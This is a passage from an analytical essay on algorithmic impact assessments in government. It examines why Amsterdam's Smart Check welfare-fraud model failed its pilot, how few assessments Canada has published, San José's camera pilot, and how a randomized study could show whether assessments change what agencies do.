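**The population was different.** More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The first model's results by citizenship imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data had something to investigate. Imagine a model that flags 60% of applications with a problem and 30% of those without one:

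| Out of 1,000 applications | Half have a problem | 7% have a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 300 | 42 |
| Mistaken flags | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 87% |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of application equally well in both columns, but in the second it sends far too many people to investigators. This probably explains much of the pilot's excess. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed it. The city could have foreseen this problem because it knew both percentages before launch.

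**The labels came from past decisions.** The model learned what earlier staff had considered worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. If staff had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model would have learned to do the same, and a test against the same records would have counted its biased flags as correct. Reweighting makes the errors more equal as measured against those records, but it can't show which old labels were wrong. It could also overcorrect if the gap among new applicants was smaller than in the old records.

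Reweighting had barely changed the gap between men and women in the tests, so something other than overcorrection must have turned a bias against men into one against women.

**Chance may have played a part.** Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but the z-score would be 1.4, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many men and women, the z-score would be 2.2 and the same relative gap would count as significant. With error rates of 10% and 12.2%, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many applicants as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

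Bias against smaller groups is even harder to detect. A group that makes up 5% of applicants would have had about 80 people in the pilot and perhaps eight mistaken flags, so four more would have raised its error rate by half. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

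**Staff may have behaved differently in the pilot than in an earlier trial.** A flag counts as mistaken only when an employee concludes there was nothing to investigate. In the trial, staff rechecked old applications and their conclusions affected no one, whereas in the pilot they handled live cases that the model had already labelled. If they were more willing to confirm flags on men and foreigners, more of the recorded mistaken flags would be for women and Dutch citizens, even if the model treated everyone alike. This is speculation, but it would fit the pattern in the caseworkers' own results. The city could have tested it by having a second employee judge a sample of cases without seeing the label or the applicant's details.

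### Did the assessment work?

People who followed the project closely draw conflicting lessons from it. Some think the process worked as it should, because the city tested the model on a limited number of people, saw that it fell short and gave it up before using it on everyone. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had liked that the city wanted to see whether the system worked instead of insisting that it must. But he and others on the team thought the results didn't justify scrapping it, and they wanted perhaps 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in roughly 4,000 to 6,000 more applications, enough to make the comparison between men and women much clearer but not enough to do the same for small groups.

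Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* instead emphasizes the failure. The city had followed all the usual advice, including bias tests, outside experts, an explainable model and a human rights assessment, and none of it predicted what the pilot would show. Pilots exist because earlier tests can't predict everything. But the mismatch between 50% and 7% was visible on paper, and nobody had tested how the model treated parents.

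The Participation Council and de Zwart think the city should never have tried. De Zwart objects to judging people by data on others' past behavior, and asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Hilde Weerts, who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, thinks such systems could work in some cases if done really well. But she says in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, a Cursor article from Eindhoven University of Technology, that they are so expensive that the money may be better spent on preventing fraud.

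Simply refusing the system leaves the old process in place, and that was biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls stopping "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to caseworkers who wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated and says her group had always said so. She wanted the city to deal with living costs and its own distrust of claimants.

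The pilot deserves more credit than the earlier assessments because it exposed faults they had missed, and the city acted on them. Whether scoring welfare applicants is legitimate is a political question that the pilot can't settle, but it weakened the practical case for scoring them. The model was supposed to justify the intrusion by finding more problems with fewer investigations.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

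Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city couldn't meet its condition of ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty. No pilot could have met that condition, because even a very large one leaves some uncertainty and there is always another combination of groups to check. Weerts similarly says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

Amsterdam's auditors had noticed this gap and advised the mayor and aldermen to make the decisions about fairness themselves, and to discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to aim for. The mayor and aldermen agreed in their reply of October 10, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised that high-risk algorithms would come to them for approval, but the pilot had already ended.

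A usable approval record is more specific. At the benefits agency, the director could sign a record accepting version 2.1 for 12 months, knowing that an estimated 1,500 people a year will be investigated needlessly. The record could specify that payments will continue during investigations, and that the director will suspend the tool if any listed group's rate of mistaken flags is more than 1.25 times the average, once there are enough cases to tell. The project manager shouldn't sign it, because a manager who has spent four years on a system has an interest in launching it.

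### Publishing, monitoring and reassessing

Amsterdam listed Smart Check in the public register before the pilot. The entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the system as "out of use". But it still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than staff do. It gives no pilot results, so a reader could conclude that the city had abandoned a system that worked.

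Elected representatives may also receive little information about algorithms. Utrecht's council gets only general information, and Rekenkamer Utrecht recommends clear indicators and firm agreements about what the council receives.

Some problems show up in monitoring much sooner than others. If a tool that should flag 7% of applications flags 30% of the first 200, staff will see 60 flags instead of about 14 and can stop using the tool within days. A difference between groups may take a year of data to confirm. The agency should check the volume of flags every week and group results over a rolling 12 months, along with complaints and how often staff overrule the tool.

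It should also keep checking some randomly chosen people whom the tool did not flag, because a new model trained only on flagged cases will repeat the old tool's pattern of selection. In a letter apparently from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam said it planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects its enforcement staff. Recording the results by group would give the city a fairer benchmark for its caseworkers than it had when it built Smart Check. A separate report the city promised on human bias in the welfare process had been postponed several times by mid-2025.

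The team should reassess the system after any change that could alter the results, such as retraining, a new threshold, another data source, different applicants or new instructions to staff, and repeat all the tests, including those for groups that the change was not meant to affect. For example, Amsterdam's reweighting closed the gap for nationality but widened the one for parents. When a supplier runs the model, the customer may not know that something has changed, so the contract should require notice of each new version and time to test it before it goes live.

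## Whether assessments change what organizations do

Amsterdam gave up its welfare model after a pilot went badly, but one case is not enough to establish how often assessments have an effect, or what kind. An agency planning a tool to flag benefit claims could write an assessment and file it away, change the design (perhaps by continuing to pay people while it investigates them), or decide not to buy the tool. A fourth possible outcome is that fewer claimants go without money they are owed. Researchers can count documents easily and design changes with some effort, but they learn of abandoned systems only if someone kept a record. Reducing harm is the purpose of an assessment, and it is the hardest of the four outcomes to measure.

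A requirement to assess can also change what organizations do before any assessment takes place. When researchers at Cornell asked employers about New York's hiring law, one company replied that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs there. If the law was the reason, the company stopped using the tools to avoid an audit.

### How many assessments Canada has published

Canada's federal departments have published assessments slowly. An early count found only one, from the Treasury Board, which had written the directive requiring them (Research Money, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*). The public register held 18 in April 2024 (CTV News, *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*), and departments had published 22 by that August (Kaye, 2025, *AI Governance on the Ground*). The immigration department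 (IRCC) had published seven by December 2023, according to its *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question that also asked whether the department had broken the directive and what consequences had followed.

These numbers look small compared with the number of systems. In November 2025, the government released its first register of federal AI, which lists over 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 entries and found that few mentioned a completed assessment. They also cite a separate Western University database in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public assessment.

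The 4% is not a compliance rate, because a department needs no assessment for a tool that plays no part in decisions about people, and many federal tools translate, search or summarize documents for staff. If only 40 of the 303 tools needed an assessment, 12 would be 30% of them. Outsiders can't work out the compliance rate because entries in the new register often omit the necessary information. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. The border agency's entry for a tool that flags high-risk travelers lists 28 banks of personal data but includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

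Some systems don't appear in the register, at least by name. One is Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to condense visa applications. IRCC maintains that Chinook is not AI, but it could still need an assessment because the directive covers any technology that assists an official's judgment. However, systems that departments acquired before April 2020 are exempt until they change significantly, which may include Chinook.

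In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggests the easy improvement of linking each register entry to its assessment where one is available. She notes that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal and that "some are". The Treasury Board's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, had already listed the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

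### One visa assessment and the people it covers

A published assessment may still be of little use to the people it covers. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared IRCC's assessment of a system for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. It can't refuse anyone, and officers make every final decision without seeing the system's rules or its analysis of the case. The department rated the system Level II, or moderate impact, but rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only favorable findings.

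Only nine of the form's 65 risk questions call for a long answer, so readers learn little about which facts determine an applicant's tier or what difference the tier makes. The department reported having a gender analysis and processes for testing bias and checking data quality, but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public.

The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped them into 42 topics, and three of these, containing about 5% of the posts, concerned these visas. The applicants were mostly trying to work out the rules from one another's results. One described a friend who was refused for insufficient funds despite having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover. Others watched the official processing time rise from around 210 days to more than 390 and compared it with how long their own applications had taken. One woman wanted her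 parents with her when she gave birth in November and was afraid that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

The roughly 160 posts came from people who chose to write them, so they can't show how applicants in general feel. They also don't show that the sorting system caused any refusal or delay, and the researchers didn't ask whether the writers had read the assessment. The posts do reveal a harm that the department's reasoning leaves out. A system that only approves applications can still make some people wait longer if it moves other applications ahead of theirs. It could also shorten everyone's wait by freeing officers' time. The form doesn't show which of these happened.

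Outside reviewers at the National Research Council recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks, for the same system. IRCC kept its decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, because they are easier to explain. That was a defensible answer, but the review would count as a failure in a study that measured only design changes.

Lawyers get more from these documents than applicants seem to. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that the department's assessments are his main public source on the systems that affect his clients, though he has criticized the assessment process. He found the gender analysis attached to one assessment most useful, and had not expected the department to publish it.

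### San José's cameras

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society has tried to give affected people a larger role in assessments. Its pilots include a test by community members of a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence, a community-led assessment of data centers, and a project in which workers collect data on how algorithms set their pay. The lab's list of pilots describes what each one does but doesn't report what changed afterwards. A fuller account is available for one pilot, in San José, California.

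In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether software could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. Staff mounted cameras on a city vehicle, drove it around one district, and gave the images to companies to train their software. The software looked for potholes, dumped rubbish and blocked bike lanes. It also looked for tents and for vehicles that people were living in.

The city's privacy office was already working with the lab on an assessment. Residents wanted to know whether the city would use the results to help homeless people or to punish them, and they raised concerns about high rents and long waits for shelter. Before the assessment was finished, The Guardian put the pilot on its front page. After a fierce public reaction, the city dropped its plan to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

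Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, write that the article raised many of the same concerns as the residents but was more successful in getting the city to act. They worked on the assessment and had good reason to credit it with the city's action, so their account is more believable because they don't. The assessment may still have influenced the city, since residents had identified road safety as a priority during it. Because the assessment had not finished, we can't know whether the city would have changed course without the article.

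Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public, publish early findings, and consider working with journalists and advocacy groups. City staff told them that a public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. They acknowledge a drawback to this advice. Assessors usually need the organization's cooperation to see the system at all, and an organization may be less willing to let in people who are also briefing reporters.

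### Records of systems that organizations drop

Researchers can count the documents produced under New York's law, but the studies of those documents did not track what employers did with their tools after an audit found a low impact ratio.

Under memorandum M-25-21, a US federal agency that can't meet the required practices for a high-impact AI system must stop using it or obtain a waiver from its chief AI officer. The compliance deadline passed in April 2026, so agencies should have records of which systems they kept, waived or withdrew.

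Totals from those records would be easy to misread. If an agency lists 40 high-impact systems before the deadline and 30 after it, it may have withdrawn ten because of what it found, decided that ten no longer counted as high-impact, or let ten contracts run out that it never meant to renew. A waiver can be a sensible exception for a hospital system that patients depend on, or a way to put off an awkward test. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to follow individual systems and read the reasons officials gave at the time.

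### What older kinds of assessment achieved

For decades, governments have assessed how their policies affect health, equality and the environment. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* brings together studies of whether these assessments made a difference.

| What researchers studied | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 135 health impact assessments from several countries | Health issues entering plans, and anyone acting on them | Little evidence of either |
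| 47 health impact assessments in Australia and New Zealand | Direct changes to the policy | 65% |
| 45 authors of health impact assessments in those two countries | The authors' own view of whether their work made a difference | 94% thought so |
| 17 case studies of health impact assessments | Any effect, including indirect ones | 16 of 17, but no plan cancelled |
| 50 US environmental justice cases | A remedy, such as a stopped project, a cleanup or compensation | 33 (66%) |

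The first two studies asked different questions, so their results need not conflict. Gray and colleagues, who reviewed the 135 assessments, looked for health issues in finished plans and for signs that the plans had been carried out. A ministry can rewrite a paragraph because of an assessment, which would count as a direct change, and then never fund the measures it describes. Finding little evidence of an effect also doesn't mean there was none, because a reviewer has nothing to find if nobody followed up the assessment.

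The choice of cases could explain much of the rest. Suppose 30 of 100 assessments changed a policy. If researchers study 80% of the successful ones but only 20% of the others, perhaps because people are happier to discuss a success, they will have 24 successes and 14 failures. They would report that 63% changed policy, more than twice the true share. This example doesn't show whether the same thing happened in Australia and New Zealand, but it does show that an ordinary amount of selection could produce a gap this large.

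The 94% reported by the people who wrote the assessments is far above the 65% for direct policy changes, which makes sense if they also counted new contacts, better technical skills or a wider understanding of health. Those are real benefits, and the Scottish Government review reports that learning is the effect researchers most often describe as working well. But people who have spent months on an assessment are poor judges of whether it had an effect. In a 2018 WHO survey of 64 practitioners, more called health assessments ineffective than effective, though the survey did not clearly define effectiveness.

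The 65% figure can't predict results for AI, because a health assessment usually examines a public policy that officials are still drafting, while an employer may be assessing a finished product that it can't redesign. The measurement problems do apply to AI too. Surveying AI ethics teams about their own assessments, or collecting case studies that companies volunteered, would probably produce too high a figure.

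Timing probably matters for AI assessments too, because an assessment completed after a decision can mostly just justify it. The OECD found little clear evidence that the Dutch government's combined assessment framework affected decisions, and noted that officials tended to complete it late in the process. The team running Canada's Knockri hiring pilot also filled in the country's assessment form late, after choosing the vendor.

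The environmental justice cases show the strongest effects in the table, including closed sites and cancelled projects. They also involved communities with a stake in the outcome. Other US research in the review found that state regulators paid more attention to communities with active advocacy organizations. Community organizing may therefore have contributed as much to the remedies as the analysis did, which is similar to what happened in San José.

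### Selbst's argument about firms

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, UCLA law professor Selbst (2021) explains why legally requiring assessments might produce a lot of paperwork but few better systems. Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, so Selbst argues that the law has to rely on companies to carry out the assessments. The law also has to be flexible, because a hiring tool and a medical tool go wrong in different ways.

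That flexibility lets each company interpret the duty in terms of what it already cares about, such as cost, lawsuits and reputation. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this process in US employment law. Companies responded to vague rules against discrimination by setting up offices, policies and training, and judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, whether or not the workplace had become fairer. Even a company acting in good faith could treat an impact assessment the same way, with a template, a responsible officer and a sign-off, without changing how its engineers work.

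Selbst separates two goals of impact assessments. The first is to make designers think about harm early enough to prevent it. He expects this to work only in organizations that feel a social obligation and aren't merely complying. The second is to record what designers decided and why, so that the public and lawmakers can learn from it. He thinks this second goal can justify a law requiring assessments even if many companies comply grudgingly.

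The developer of software that screens job applicants might write a worthless paragraph about fairness to carers and still have to disclose that it trained the software on ten years of one firm's hiring decisions. A lawyer or legislator could use that information. Closed questions reveal much less, so a form like Canada's, where nine of 65 questions ask for long answers, is a poor way to inform them.

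The pressures that weaken the design work also affect how assessments are written. A company that expects to see its assessment in court will have lawyers edit it, and some New York employers apparently paid for audits and then kept them private. Companies might be more candid if they filed assessments confidentially with a regulator, which could publish general lessons from them. But journalists and applicants would then be unable to read the assessments themselves.

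Selbst doesn't claim that assessments are enough. He accepts that some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately, and that legislators who pass a weak law may not get another chance. He still supports assessments because, he argues, strict rules written without knowing how companies build these systems would be partly guesswork.

### Who has used the documents, and with what result

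If Selbst is right about documentation, there should be cases where an outsider obtained an assessment and used what it contained to force a response. The clearest case in the Scottish Government review predates AI assessments. In the late 1990s, Northern Ireland's scheme for checking whether policies treated people fairly became a basis for formal investigations, and for at least one judicial review, over religious imbalance in college admissions.

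In the AI cases, outsiders learned about the systems, but none of the cases shows that this changed what an organization did. Canadian immigration lawyers learned which facts affected how a tool sorted applicants, but Kaye reports no decision that changed as a result. In the visa study, Das and colleagues could compare the official reasoning with applicants' accounts, but nobody had to reply to the published comparison. In New York, the state comptroller's staff found potential problems in published audits, but the city declined to investigate them fully. Reporters used Amsterdam's documents to show in detail how its model had failed, but the city had already stopped using it.

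In the San José case, the Guardian broke the story before the lab had finished its assessment. The case therefore supports the claim that public pressure can force a change that an assessment can only recommend, not the claim that assessments themselves change what organizations do.

In these cases, AI assessments gave outsiders information about the systems, but no court or regulator used one to compel a change. That may be partly because the assessments are so new. All of these AI examples also come from governments or from a law that required publication. Selbst's argument is mainly about private companies, whose assessments outsiders usually can't get.

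### A study that could establish cause

Comparing organizations that do assessments with those that don't would be misleading, because careful organizations probably do more assessments and would cause less harm anyway. A government could solve this by requiring assessments in stages and choosing the order at random. If it had 60 agencies, for example, 20 could start each year for three years. During the first year, the 40 agencies still waiting would show what would have happened without the requirement.

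Researchers would start recording at least a year before the first group began, and would collect the same information everywhere:

| Outcome | What to record in every agency |
|---|---|
| A document exists | Whether the agency finished an assessment before launch, and how many questions it answered with evidence |
| The design changes | Dated plans from before and after, compared by reviewers who don't know which group the agency is in |
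| The agency stops or doesn't buy a system | Every proposal, including those that never reach a contract, with the reason for dropping it |
| People suffer less harm | Wrong decisions per 1,000 people, from independent checks of randomly chosen cases |

To measure harm, reviewers should decide a sample of cases afresh, in agencies with and without a duty to do assessments, and count the agencies' mistakes. Complaints would be a poor measure because an agency that has just done an assessment may explain people's rights to them better, so complaints could rise while mistakes fall. The count should cover everyone an agency serves, including people whose cases no software handled. If the duty leads an agency to drop its worst tool, the average quality of the remaining tools will rise, but claimants benefit only if whatever replaces the tool is better.

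The effect is the change in the agencies that started early, $E$, minus the change in those still waiting, $W$:

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}})$$

If wrongly suspended payments fall from 15 to 11 per 1,000 claimants in the early group and from 14 to 13 in the waiting group, the estimated effect of the duty is the drop of four minus the drop of one, or three fewer per 1,000. Using the early group alone would give an estimate of four fewer.

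Agencies that know their turn is coming may start improving early, and a vendor that fixes its product for one agency will usually sell the fixed version to the others. Both would make the duty seem less effective than it is. Agencies might also relabel systems to keep them out of scope, so researchers need a list of all systems, not only those that agencies put forward.

Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose agencies normally drop 20% of proposed systems before launch and the duty raises this to 30%. A simple comparison would need about 590 proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because proposals from the same agency tend to be similar, the number needed could rise to around 850. Canada's entire federal register has 409 systems. Comparing each agency with its own past would help, but a single government might still have to run the study for years or join with other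 governments.

Under Canada's scoring rules, systems that score just above 25% of the maximum need an outside reviewer and those just below don't. A researcher could compare the two groups to estimate the effect of review, but the comparison could mislead because departments score their own systems. A department that wanted to avoid review could end up just below the line, and the groups would then differ in more than whether they were reviewed.

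The same random assignment could test Selbst's claim about documentation. All 60 agencies would eventually do assessments, but a randomly chosen half would publish them in full and the other half would send them only to a regulator. If publication matters, the agencies that publish should get more questions from lawyers, journalists and legislators, and make more changes afterward. If agencies write less candidly for the public, reviewers should be able to measure the difference by comparing the two sets of assessments.

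In Europe, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies from December 2027 to banks that score people for credit, but not to ordinary private employers that use hiring tools. Researchers could begin recording now how both groups choose, change and drop their systems. Because the duty won't be assigned at random, and lending and hiring differ in many ways, the comparison would be rougher than a randomized one. But without earlier figures, researchers won't be able to tell whether wrongful refusals have fallen in 2028.
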